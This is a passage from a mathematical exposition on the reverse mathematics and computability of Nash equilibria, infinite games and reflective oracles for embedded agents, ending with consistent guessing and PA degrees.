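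RCA0 proves the intermediate value theorem, and Tanaka concludes from this that the real numbers of RCA0 form a real closed field. We can therefore repeat the proof from Tarski's axioms line by line in RCA0. The same argument works for games of any other fixed size.

Covering all sizes in a single theorem is harder because the sentence for size s, σₛ, grows with s. To reason about all these sentences together, RCA0 needs a definition of truth for sentences about the reals, but the reals do not form a set in second-order arithmetic. *An introduction to Special Session on Professor Tanaka's Works* (Yamazaki, 2015) reports that the solution was to define truth through quantifier elimination, which turns each formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers. With a suitable definition of truth, *The strong soundness theorem for real closed fields and Hilbert's Nullstellensatz* (Sakamoto and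 Tanaka, 2004) shows in RCA0 that the real numbers satisfy every theorem of real closed fields, whatever its length.

This suggests a proof for all sizes. WKL0 proves Nash's theorem for every s, so it proves that Tarski's axioms don't refute any σₛ, and hence that they prove every σₛ. "For every s there is a proof of σₛ" is a Π⁰₂ statement, so RCA0 also proves it, by Harrington's conservation theorem. By Sakamoto and Tanaka's theorem, every σₛ is then true of the reals. This is only a sketch, since one would still have to check that "true" in their sense provides an actual list of probabilities when the length of the list is a variable. Neither this argument nor the one for a fixed size comes from the published work on games. For finite games, Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, state only that WKL0 is sufficient.

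The computable real numbers form a real closed field, so by the same argument every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium with computable probabilities. Nash's map for such a game therefore has a computable fixed point, unlike Baigger's map of the square.

### Two players: the Lemke-Howson algorithm

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson proved that equilibria exist in two-player games, using only linear equations and counting. Their proof assumes that all payoffs are positive, which one can arrange by adding a constant to every payoff.

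A list x gives each action of player 1 a weight of at least 0, and the weights need not add up to 1. The list is allowed if no action of player 2 has a payoff above 1 against it. Lists y for player 2 are defined in the same way, and each player's allowed lists form a polytope. Every action of either player is a label, and a list has the label a if action a has weight 0 in the list or a payoff of exactly 1 against it. If allowed lists x and y together have every label, then every action is either unused or a best response. Dividing each list by its sum then gives an equilibrium, unless all the weights are 0.

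The algorithm starts with all weights at 0, where each label occurs exactly once. It drops one label by moving along an edge of one polytope to the next corner, where it picks up a label. If this is the label it dropped first, the algorithm stops. Otherwise the new label occurs in both lists, so the algorithm drops the older copy by moving along an edge of the other polytope.

For the two drivers, we can start by raising driver 1's weight on the bridge, w. Driver 2's payoff is w from the bridge and 2w from the ferry, so the ferry's payoff reaches 1 first, at w = 1/2. The label "driver 2's ferry" now occurs twice, because the ferry's payoff is 1 and its weight in driver 2's list is 0, so we raise that weight, v. Driver 1's payoff is 3v from the bridge and 2v from the ferry, so the bridge's payoff reaches 1 first, at v = 1/3. This restores the missing label and gives the equilibrium in which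 driver 1 takes the bridge and driver 2 takes the ferry.

If no ties occur, each pair of corners on the route has at most one way in and one way out, so the route cannot return to an earlier pair. There are finitely many corners, so the route must end at another pair with all the labels. Perturbing the payoffs slightly removes any ties. The same reasoning underlies End of the Line, the central problem of PPAD. The route can be exponentially long. Each step involves only solving linear equations, so a two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities.

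### Three or more players: irrational probabilities

With three players the equations are no longer linear. Nash and Lloyd Shapley described a three-player poker game in 1950 whose payoffs are rational but whose equilibrium probabilities are not. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, give a simpler example, with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. They first rule out every equilibrium in which some player is certain of an action. In any other equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between the two actions, which gives the equations

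2x₂ − x₂x₃ = 1, x₁ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ = 1 and 3x₁x₂ = 1,

where xᵢ is the probability that player i chooses the first action. Eliminating x₁ and x₂ leaves x₃² + 3x₃ − 1 = 0, so x₃ = (√13 − 3)/2, which is about 0.303. The game has no other equilibrium. No algorithm that only solves linear equations with rational coefficients could find it, and a proof of Nash's theorem for three players needs at least the existence of square roots.

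For four or more players, the same paper constructs games whose only equilibrium has probabilities that no formula with roots of any order can express. Orzech and Rinard (2026) go further in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, with a proof that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found. For every n ≥ 4, they construct an n-player game with integer payoffs, two actions per player and only one equilibrium. Each probability in that equilibrium is a root of an irreducible polynomial of degree !n, the number of ways to rearrange n objects so that none stays in place. For ten players the degree is 1,334,961, and none of the polynomial's coefficients is 0. Such an equilibrium is computable, but a player following it exactly might have to store the whole polynomial.

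### Why no single program finds an equilibrium

Every computable game has a computable equilibrium. If the payoffs are integers, a single program can find an equilibrium for every game. If the payoffs are given as approximations to real numbers, no single program can do this, even for games with one player and two actions.

Suppose the player chooses between a payoff of 0 and a payoff of e, and let p be the probability of choosing e.

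| Payoff e | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| positive | p = 1 |
| 0 | every p from 0 to 1 |
| negative | p = 0 |

As with the plateau maps, a program would have to give the same answer for e = 0, some tiny positive e and some tiny negative e, and no answer is correct for both signs. In *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, Crook and Pauly (2021) identify this game with LLPO. In LLPO, a program is given two searches, at most one of which can succeed, and must name one that never does. To solve LLPO using the game, let e be 2⁻ᵏ if the first search succeeds at step k, −2⁻ᵏ if the second does, and 0 if neither does. If p > 0, the second search never succeeds, and if p < 1, the first never succeeds. A program can always confirm at least one of these inequalities.

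The player's best payoff, max(0, e), is easy to compute from e, and only the choice of action is hard to compute. Crook and Pauly prove similar results for all finite games. A single program finds the equilibrium of every game that has a unique equilibrium, and if a player receives the same payoff in every equilibrium, a program can compute that payoff.

This difficulty creates a need for stronger axioms when there is an infinite sequence of games. Suppose the nth game has one player and payoffs 0 and eₙ, for n = 0, 1, 2, … . A sequence of equilibria, one for each game, would solve infinitely many instances of LLPO at once, which requires weak König's lemma. Peng and Peng prove that the existence of equilibria is equivalent to weak König's lemma, using a single game with countably many players. Player i chooses a number xᵢ from 0 to 1 and receives rᵢxᵢ, regardless of what the other players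 choose.

The axioms needed here also depend on how the games are coded. Peng found that the existence of equilibria for sequences of finite games is equivalent to ACA0, even with one player. Peng and Peng explain that this result relies on games whose lists of actions are not given in full. Each game has an action 0, and a second action if and only if a certain search succeeds. If the second action has a higher payoff, the player must choose it whenever it exists, so a sequence of equilibria shows which searches succeed. When the complete lists are part of the input, WKL0 is enough.

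### How uncomputable is the search for equilibria?

With two players, an equilibrium can also encode a division. Let 0 ≤ a ≤ b. Player 1 chooses Up with probability x, and player 2 chooses Left with probability y.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | −1 for player 1, b − a for player 2 | 1 for player 1, 0 for player 2 |
| Down | 0 for player 1, −a for player 2 | 0 for both |

Player 2's expected payoff is bx − a for Left and 0 for Right. If bx > a, player 2 is certain to choose Left, so player 1 chooses Down. Then x = 0, which contradicts bx > a. If bx < a, player 2 is certain to choose Right, so player 1 chooses Up. Then x = 1, which contradicts bx < a. So bx = a in every equilibrium. If b > 0, then x = a/b, but if b = 0, x can take any value. A program cannot distinguish a tiny b from 0.

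Pauly proved in 2010 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is equivalent, under Weihrauch reducibility, to solving finitely many equations bx = a at the same time. For games with more players, Crook and Pauly show that two rounds of such equations are enough, where the second round may depend on the answers to the first. A program can therefore translate any finite game into a two-player game, use any equilibrium of that game to construct a second two-player game, and turn any equilibrium of the second game into an equilibrium of the original. Crook and Pauly find it plausible that one round is always enough, but have not been able to prove it.

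Crook and Pauly first choose a support, a set of actions such that all other actions have probability 0. For a given support, the equilibrium conditions are a system of polynomial inequalities. If the system has no solution, a program can eventually detect this, because the possible profiles form a compact set. The program can therefore discard unsuitable supports, although it can't tell whether it has discarded them all. To solve the system for a suitable support, Crook and Pauly adapt cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a standard method that eliminates one variable at a time. The usual version has to test whether coefficients are 0, which is impossible for real numbers known only through approximations, so their version produces a longer list of candidates, at least one of which is a solution.

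Finding equilibria is strictly easier than weak König's lemma. Crook and Pauly show that a program can do it if it may erase its output and start again finitely many times. For bx = a, it could print 1/2 until it detects that b > 0, and then start again with a/b. After its last restart, such a program runs as an ordinary computation, so every computable input has a computable output. Kleene's tree is computable and infinite but has no computable path, so no program of this kind can find paths through all infinite trees.

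A program that tosses coins can also find equilibria. To solve bx = a, it can pick a random number n, examine b to n digits, and print a/b if this shows that b > 0. Otherwise it prints 1/2 and reports a failure if b later turns out to be positive. This succeeds with positive probability for every a and b, but that probability may be tiny if b is tiny. Crook and Pauly report that a randomised program for finding equilibria can either detect its own failures or have a known minimum chance of success, but not both.

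Finding Nash equilibria nevertheless takes more than Brouwer's theorem in dimension one. Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl show in *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) that a device for finding zeros of continuous functions that change sign is not enough, because a single use of it cannot solve both a division and an instance of LLPO.

Crook and Pauly argue that computability matters more in game theory than in most of mathematics, because an equilibrium is supposed to result from the players' own decisions. If each player could work out their part of an equilibrium from the payoffs, the players together would have computed one.

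### Infinitely many actions

The argument from real closed fields fails when a player has infinitely many actions, because a mixed strategy is then a probability measure, which finitely many real numbers cannot in general describe. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that an equilibrium still exists if there are finitely many players, compact action sets and continuous payoffs.

Peng, Peng and Yamazaki (2023), in *Mixed Nash equilibria for continuous games and reverse mathematics*, proved Glicksberg's theorem in ACA0. They approximated the game by finite games and took the limit of a convergent subsequence of their equilibria. They also showed that the existence of such subsequences is equivalent to ACA0, but this left open whether the existence of equilibria requires ACA0. Peng and Peng have now shown that, for games whose compactness data are part of the input, Glicksberg's theorem is equivalent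 to weak König's lemma and so does not require ACA0.

Their proof avoids subsequences, as the derivation of Kakutani's theorem from weak König's lemma does. They describe a measure by its averages of countably many simple functions, and express the equilibrium conditions as a list of closed conditions on these averages. Any finite part of the list involves only finitely many actions, and Nash's theorem for the game restricted to these actions gives an equilibrium that satisfies that part. By compactness, some measures satisfy the whole list.

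The reversal needs only one player. Let T be an infinite tree of 0-1 sequences. The player chooses an infinite sequence α and loses 2⁻ᵐ for every m ≥ 1 such that the first m entries of α are not in T. This loss is the sum from the reversal of the minimum principle, and it can be arbitrarily small. An equilibrium must therefore have an expected loss of 0, so it gives probability 0 to every finite sequence outside T. To find a path, we start with the empty sequence and repeatedly add a 0 or a 1. At each step, at least one of the two extensions keeps half or more of the current probability, and a program can find one that keeps more than a quarter by approximating both probabilities. Every sequence found this way has positive probability and so belongs to T.

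The same equivalence holds even when payoffs are smooth. Peng and Peng prove it for symmetric two-player zero-sum games on [0,1] whose payoff is a power series with rational coefficients that converges everywhere. Approximate equilibria need only RCA0, which proves that for every ε > 0, a game with finitely many players has a profile with rational probabilities on finitely many actions in which no player can gain more than ε by switching.

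### Infinite games of perfect information

The strongest axioms in this area come from games without chance or hidden moves. Two players take turns choosing natural numbers, each seeing all earlier moves, and the resulting infinite sequence decides who wins. The game is open if every win for player 1 is certain after finitely many moves. It is clopen if the winner is always certain after finitely many moves, even if there is no fixed limit on how many. Open and clopen determinacy are the statements that in every game of the given kind, one player has a winning strategy.

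A game with only three moves can need more than weak König's lemma. Player 1 names a program. Player 2 answers either "it never halts" or "it halts within m steps", choosing the number m. If the answer is "it never halts", player 1 names a number k and wins if the program halts within k steps. If the answer is "it halts within m steps", player 2 wins if that is true. A program can determine the winner of any play. Player 1 has no winning strategy, because player 2 always has a correct answer available. But any winning strategy for player 2 answers correctly for every program, so it computes the set of halting programs. According to Crook and Pauly, Michael Rabin described a three-round game in 1957 in which player 2 has a winning strategy but no computable one.

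Longer games can encode questions about programs that consult the set of halting programs, then about programs that consult the answers to those questions, and so on. A clopen game has no limit on the number of moves, so this sequence of questions can continue along any well-ordering. John Steel proved in the 1970s that clopen determinacy and open determinacy are both equivalent over RCA0 to ATR0, which allows one to repeat arithmetical comprehension along any well-ordering.

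The proof of clopen determinacy in ATR0 labels each position with its winner, working backwards from the positions where the winner is already decided. A position where player 1 moves is a win for player 1 if at least one move leads to a win for player 1, and a win for player 2 if every move leads to a win for player 2. The rule for player 2's turns is the same with the roles exchanged. A position can have infinitely many possible moves, so the labelling may have to continue even after infinitely many stages.

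If every move must be 0 or 1, the labelling ends after finitely many stages. This is because the positions where the winner is still uncertain form a tree without an infinite path, and weak König's lemma implies that this tree is finite. Takako Nemoto, MedYahya Ould MedSalem and Tanaka proved in 2007 that clopen and open determinacy for these games are both equivalent to weak König's lemma.

*Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2014) compares Nash equilibria with subgame-perfect equilibria in games with more than two outcomes. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies must be optimal from every position, including positions that the game never reaches. Finding a Nash equilibrium in these games requires answering only finitely many more questions of the form "does this search ever succeed?" than in games with just a winner and a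 loser. Finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium requires answering infinitely many. For example, suppose that player 1, when offered any one of the games G₀, G₁, G₂, …, may either enter it or take a sure payoff of 1/2. Winning Gₙ pays 1 and losing it pays 0, so player 1 should enter Gₙ exactly when player 1 can win it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore reveals the winner of every Gₙ.

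## How does a fixed point theorem yield a reflective oracle?

A Nash equilibrium describes what players do, but not how one program could work out what another program will do. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. They can't both predict correctly, because player 1 would then choose the same side as player 2, while player 2 would choose the opposite side from player 1. If each program tries to simulate the other, neither simulation ends.

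An oracle is a device that answers, in a single step, questions that a program may be unable to answer. An oracle for the halting problem would let a player predict any ordinary program, but not always an opponent that consults the same oracle. Game theory avoids this problem by allowing mixed strategies. In the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, for example, both players toss fair coins. But a game comes with an explicit list of players, whereas a program running in the world is a part of it like any other. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore looked for an oracle that lets an agent treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment.

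### The definition and the liar machine

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can toss coins with any rational bias and call an oracle O. Each call names a machine M and a rational number p from 0 to 1, and O answers 0 or 1, possibly at random. Let O(M, p) be the probability that the answer is 1. The oracle is reflective if

P(M returns 1) > p implies O(M, p) = 1, and

P(M returns 1) < p implies O(M, p) = 0,

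for every p and every machine M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. Here M itself runs with the oracle O. If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, then O(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

The oracle randomizes independently on each call, even when two calls name the same M and p. Otherwise player 2 in Matching Pennies could repeat player 1's call, get the same answer, and choose the opposite side every time.

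A program can refer to its own source code, so there is a "liar" machine L that calls O on (L, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer. Let x = O(L, 1/2), so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the definition would require x = 1, and then 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the definition would require x = 0, and then 1 − x would be 1. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, so L returns 1 with probability 1/2. If L instead calls O with a different threshold p, the same reasoning gives x = 1 − p, so L returns 1 with probability p.

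### The existence proof

A reflective oracle would be a fixed point of a procedure that starts from any oracle O, works out the output probabilities of all machines that use it, and lets a new oracle answer according to these probabilities. However, the output probabilities do not always vary continuously with O. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a machine queries the oracle with one new question after another and returns 1 as soon as it gets the answer 1. Suppose the oracle Oₙ answers 1 with probability 1/n to each of the first n questions and always answers 0 after that. As n grows, the probability of the answer 1 tends to 0 for every question, but the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to about 0.63. With the limit oracle, which always answers 0, the machine never returns anything.

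Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the output probabilities as further unknowns. They look for a pair of functions (query, eval), where query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 on (M, p), and eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1. Together these values form a point of [0,1]ᴺ, because there are countably many machines and thresholds.

They then define a correspondence F on these points. A machine here includes the current contents of its memory, so one step of computation turns M into another machine N. A pair (query′, eval′) belongs to F(query, eval) if eval′ follows from one step of each machine, as in the table, and query′ comes from comparing the old eval with the threshold.

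| Next step of M | eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Becomes N | eval(N) |
| Tosses a coin and becomes N with probability r, otherwise N′ | r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′) |
| Calls the oracle on (K, p) and becomes N if the answer is 0, N′ if it is 1 | (1 − q)·eval(N) + q·eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |

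The value query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If eval(M) = p, it can be any number from 0 to 1. The answer therefore jumps at the threshold, as the indifferent drivers jumped from one route to the other in the example for Kakutani's theorem.

Each set F(query, eval) restricts every coordinate either to a single value or to the whole interval [0,1], so it is nonempty, closed and convex. To see that the graph is closed, take a sequence of points in the graph that converges in every coordinate. Each equation for eval′ involves at most three old values, so it still holds in the limit. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then eval(M) > p for all sufficiently late points in the sequence, so query′(M, p) = 1 at those points and in the limit. The case eval(M) < p is similar. By Ky Fan's theorem, F has a fixed point.

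At a fixed point, let the oracle answer 1 on (M, p) with probability query(M, p). By induction on the number of steps T,

P(M returns 1 within T steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M returns 0 within T steps).

For T = 0, the inequalities only require eval(M) to be between 0 and 1. If they hold for T, the equations in the table imply that they hold for T + 1. If M halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, the two outer terms approach the same number as T grows. Then eval(M) equals the probability that M returns 1, and the condition on query makes the oracle reflective.

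The proof also works if we fix some of the oracle's answers in advance and require the reflective conditions only for the others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the argument to machines with more than two possible outputs.

### Machines that may not halt

The fixed point satisfies a stronger pair of conditions, which apply to every machine:

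P(M returns 1) > p implies O(M, p) = 1, and

P(M returns 0) > 1 − p implies O(M, p) = 0.

Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5, but the conditions do not restrict its answers in between. At the fixed point, eval(M) is some number from 0.3 to 0.5, and the answers change from 1 to 0 there. The oracle thus divides the 0.2 probability of running forever arbitrarily between the outputs 1 and 0. The machine with endless questions causes no problem for the same reason. Its eval can still be 0.63 in the limit, which is allowed because the machine never returns anything.

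The version for all machines is stronger than the original definition but has a simpler logical form. Under the original definition, showing that an oracle gives a wrong answer about M requires showing that M halts with probability 1. This means that for every k there is a t such that M halts within t steps with probability above 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and no finite computation can confirm a statement of this form. In the version for all machines, a finite computation can detect every wrong answer. For example, an answer is wrong if M returns 1 with probability above p within t steps but O(M, p) is below 1. The oracles that satisfy this version therefore form an effectively closed set.

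An early draft of the definition, posted online, instead required the oracle to answer 0 about every machine that might fail to halt. This makes the oracle powerful enough to compute the set of halting programs. If M runs an ordinary program and returns 1 when the program halts, then O(M, 0) is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not. WKL0 therefore cannot prove that such an oracle exists.

### Which axioms the proof needs

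WKL0 is enough for the version that covers all machines. The following derivation uses the compactness scheme from the section on Kakutani's theorem and does not appear in the published work on reflective oracles.

We list the conditions that a fixed point of F must satisfy, one for each value eval(M) and one for each value query(M, p). Each condition involves at most four coordinates, and a finite computation can confirm that a point violates it. A program can therefore list balls that cover all points that violate at least one condition. Let Sₖ be the set of points that satisfy the first k conditions.

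Sₖ is nonempty by Kakutani's theorem. Only finitely many coordinates occur in the first k conditions, and we define a correspondence on the finite-dimensional cube of these coordinates. It updates a coordinate as F does if one of the k conditions governs that coordinate, and sets it to 0 otherwise. This correspondence has nonempty convex values and a closed graph, so it has a fixed point. Extending the fixed point by 0 in all other coordinates gives a point of Sₖ. By the scheme, some point lies in every Sₖ, and this point is a fixed point of F. The induction on T is for a Π⁰₁ statement, so it can be carried out in RCA0.

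*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that the original proof uses the axiom of choice. The derivation in WKL0 shows that this axiom is unnecessary. The paper's own construction arranges approximate oracles in a tree. At level k, an approximate oracle gives each of the first k questions an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, and a finite computation checks whether these answers are consistent so far. Any infinite path of consistent approximations converges to a reflective oracle. But the proof that the tree has consistent approximations at every level works by rounding off a reflective oracle already known to exist, so the construction still needs the fixed point argument.

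Weak König's lemma is also necessary if the machines may consult any given set. To prove this in RCA0, let T be an infinite tree of 0-1 sequences. For each sequence σ, let M_σ be the machine that searches through longer and longer extensions of σ in T. It returns 1 if the extensions starting with σ0 run out first, and 0 if those starting with σ1 run out first. Otherwise it never returns anything.

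Given a reflective oracle O for these machines, we can compute a path through T. We start with the empty sequence. At each σ, we approximate O(M_σ, 1/2) until we can confirm either that it is above 1/3, in which case we add a 1, or that it is below 2/3, in which case we add a 0. Suppose σ has infinitely many extensions in T. If only finitely many of them start with σ0, then M_σ returns 1, so O(M_σ, 1/2) = 1 and we correctly add a 1. The same holds with 0 and 1 exchanged. If infinitely many start with σ0 and infinitely many with σ1, the oracle's answer is unrestricted, but either choice is correct.

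### A variant that needs only Brouwer's theorem

In an early online discussion of these oracles, one participant pointed out that Brouwer's theorem is enough for an oracle without thresholds. A call to such an oracle names only a machine M, and the oracle answers 1 with the same probability that M returns 1. This makes query and eval the same function, O(M), and the table above defines its new values, with q = O(K) for a call about K. If we also choose 0 for outputs other than 0 and 1, each machine has exactly one new value, which depends continuously on at most three old ones, so no correspondence is needed. For a liar machine that returns the opposite of O's answer, the equation is x = 1 − x.

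Since there are infinitely many machines, the proof uses Schauder's theorem for the cube [0,1]ᴺ, which is equivalent to weak König's lemma. The variant cannot be proved from weaker axioms than the version with thresholds, because one can compute a path through T from the values O(M_σ) in the same way.

The variant is less useful for making decisions. An agent can estimate the expected utilities of two actions by calling it many times, but if they are very close, no fixed number of calls is enough to be certain which is larger. An oracle with thresholds answers this question in one call. In the same discussion, another participant suspected that exact optimality generally requires Kakutani's theorem, because the best action changes abruptly when one action's expected utility rises above another's.

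### Agents that use the oracle play a Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. Suppose the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1. A program W(a) simulates the world, including any other agents, with the agent's own action replaced by a. Let u(a) be the utility of the outcome, a rational number from 0 to 1. A machine E runs W(0) and W(1), then returns 1 with probability

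(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

This probability is above 1/2 on average exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent calls O on (E, 1/2) and takes the action that O returns. If the two actions are equally good, O may answer at random, and either answer is optimal.

The other agents in W work the same way. Each agent makes a single oracle call and then halts, so there is no infinite regress. For n agents with machines E₁, …, Eₙ, their probabilities of taking action 1 form a Nash equilibrium exactly when O satisfies the reflective conditions for these n machines at the threshold 1/2. In Matching Pennies, the oracle therefore has to answer both players' calls with fair coin tosses.

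The game of the two drivers from the section on games has several solutions. Action 1 is the bridge, and the payoffs are divided by 3 to keep them between 0 and 1. The ferry then gives a payoff of 2/3, and the bridge gives 1 to a lone driver or 1/3 to each of two. If driver 2 takes the bridge with probability x, driver 1's machine returns 1 with probability (2 − x)/3, which is above 1/2 exactly when x < 1/2. Under some reflective oracles only driver 1 takes the bridge, under others only driver 2 does, and under others each driver independently takes it with probability 1/2.

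More generally, every equilibrium of a finite game with two actions per player and rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. We fix the oracle's answers about E₁, …, Eₙ to match the equilibrium, and the existence proof supplies the rest. The equilibrium the agents play therefore depends on the oracle as well as on their programs. But if both drivers ran the same program and called O on the same machine E, they would take the bridge with the same probability, so only the equilibrium with fair coin tosses would remain.

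### Finitely many questions need only a finite game

Fallenstein and colleagues also derive the oracle's answers to finitely many questions from an equilibrium of a finite game. Let R be a set of n pairs (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ). They require that each machine Mᵢ call the oracle only on pairs in R, and at most B times in a run. Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 on (Mᵢ, pᵢ). Because the number of calls is bounded, the probability that Mᵢ returns 1 is a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ.

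The game has a main player for each pair, who chooses 1 with probability xᵢ. It also has B copies of each main player, because a machine can make the same call twice, and one player's single choice cannot represent two independent answers. For example, a machine that returns 1 only if both answers are 1 does so with probability xᵢ². Each copy has its own auxiliary player, which makes n(2B + 1) players in all. For the liar machine, n and B are both 1, giving three players.

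The game uses a variant of Matching Pennies to make a copy choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. The copy gets a payoff of 1 if it matches the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player gets a payoff of 1 if it chooses 0 when the main player chooses 0 and the copy chooses 1, or if it chooses 1 when the main player chooses 1 and the copy chooses 0. Let x and y be the probabilities that the main player and the copy choose 1. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is (1 − x)y from choosing 0 and x(1 − y) from choosing 1. If y > x, the auxiliary player does better by choosing 0, so the copy also chooses 0 to match. Then y = 0, which contradicts y > x. If y < x, the same argument gives y = 1, which contradicts y < x. So y = x in every equilibrium.

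Each main player receives pᵢ for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the player receives an amount that depends on the copies' choices and equals, in expectation, the probability that Mᵢ returns 1. In equilibrium the player therefore chooses 1 if this probability is above pᵢ and 0 if it is below, as a reflective oracle must.

The machines halt with probability 1, so a program can compute the payoffs. RCA0 is therefore enough for any fixed n and B, by the argument from real closed fields in the section on games. Weak König's lemma is necessary only when one oracle has to answer infinitely many questions, as it does for the machines M_σ.

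### An oracle for an agent's own predictor

Meulemans and colleagues adapt the existence proof to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a machine that writes out, bit by bit, everything the agent does and observes. The agent's predictor ρ is a weighted average of these machines, all with positive weights. To guarantee that ρ learns to predict the actual world, they need that world to be one of the machines. The actual world contains the agent, which uses ρ, so one of the machines that ρ averages must itself use ρ.

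The construction therefore uses an oracle that answers questions about ρ itself. Given a history h, a next bit b and a threshold p, the oracle must answer 1 if ρ(b | h) > p and 0 if ρ(b | h) < p. Since ρ averages over machines that call this same oracle, proving that the oracle exists is again a fixed point problem.

The proof again uses pairs (query, eval) and Ky Fan's theorem, but here eval(b, h) is the predicted probability of b after h. The new value of eval is the prediction ρ makes when its machines use the answers in query. This prediction comes from complete runs of the machines rather than single steps, so the proof has to show that ρ depends continuously on query.

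The machine that calls the oracle endlessly shows that this fails without restrictions. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every machine to set, without consulting the oracle, a limit N on the number of calls it makes before writing each bit. Any run with at most N calls is at most 2ᴺ times as likely under a given oracle as under one that answers by tossing fair coins. So if long runs are sufficiently rare with fair coins, they are rare with every oracle. Up to a small error, ρ then depends on only finitely many answers, so it is continuous.

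The new oracle has the advantage that machines that stop writing contribute nothing to its predictions, whereas an ordinary reflective oracle may assign their probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. But all agents that use the new oracle must have the same weights, and because their calls to it are limited, they can plan only approximately and only a finite number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues also build their agents with ordinary reflective oracles, which have neither restriction.

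The new oracle can also require stronger axioms, although Meulemans and colleagues do not discuss this. Suppose the nth machine has weight 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, …, so that the weights add up to 1. One can compute ρ's predictions for the first bit from the oracle's answer probabilities. The predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to the sum, over all machines, of each machine's weight times its probability of ever writing a bit.

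As in the reversal of the Bolzano-Weierstrass theorem, we can use this total to decide which programs halt. For a given program, let M be the machine that runs it and then writes a 0. We run all the machines until the part of the total not yet accounted for by the bits written is less than M's weight. If the program has not halted by then, it never will. The oracle therefore computes the set of halting programs, so WKL0 cannot prove that the oracle exists. ACA0 should be enough, since it can define ρ and carry out the continuity argument.

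## How uncomputable must a reflective oracle be?

A program given a reflective oracle's answer probabilities could find an infinite path through Kleene's tree. No program can do this unaided, so no program can compute these probabilities. Computing them requires only a PA degree, a level of computing power that can lie strictly between that of ordinary programs and that needed to solve the halting problem.

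### Guessing what a program returns

The consistent guessing problem, named by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is to assign 0 or 1 to every program that returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever. The guess must match whatever the program returns, but either guess is acceptable if the program runs forever. No program can solve this problem, because another program could look up the guess about itself and return the opposite.

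A complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic (PA) is a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms of PA and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. Given such a set, we can guess that a program returns 1 if the set contains the sentence "this program returns 1", and that it returns 0 otherwise. If the program returns 1, PA proves the sentence, and if it returns 0, PA proves the negation, so the guess is right in both cases.

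Conversely, we can use consistent guesses to build the extension one sentence at a time. For each sentence φ, consider a program that adds φ and its negation separately to PA and our choices so far, and searches both resulting theories for a contradiction. It returns 0 if it first finds one in the theory with φ, and 1 if it first finds one in the theory with the negation. We add φ if the guess about this program is 1, and the negation if it is 0. If our choices were consistent with PA before this step, they still are afterwards. The same argument works for the axioms of set theory, so it doesn't depend on PA in particular, though the degrees are named after it.

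A PA degree is a level of computing power sufficient for these tasks. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* describes it as the ability to extend every partial computable function with values 0 and 1 to a total one. According to *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* (2012), a set has PA degree if and only if it computes a member of every nonempty effectively closed set of 0-1 sequences. This amounts to finding a path through every infinite computable 0-1 tree. Consistent guesses are enough to find such a path, because at each fork we can guess which side runs out first, as the machines M_σ did in the previous section.

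### Why guessing is easier than the halting problem

Anyone who can solve the halting problem can guess consistently by running the programs that halt and guessing 0 for the others. The converse fails because every computable infinite binary tree has a low path. This is the low basis theorem of Jockusch and Soare, as stated in *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015). A set A is low if the ordinary halting set is enough to compute which programs with access to A halt.

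The proof shrinks the tree in stages, like Harrington's construction in the section on weak arithmetic. It starts with the given tree T and goes through a list of all programs that can read entries of a 0-1 sequence. For each program e, let U be the set of sequences σ in T that do not make e halt within as many steps as σ has entries.

- If U is infinite, replace T by U. Program e will never halt on the final path.
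- If U is finite, keep T. Program e will halt on every remaining path.

As before, the trees shrink to a single path. "U is infinite" is a Π⁰₁ statement, so we can use the halting set to decide which case holds at each step. Carrying out the construction this way also tells us, for every e, whether program e halts with the path as its oracle, so the path is low.

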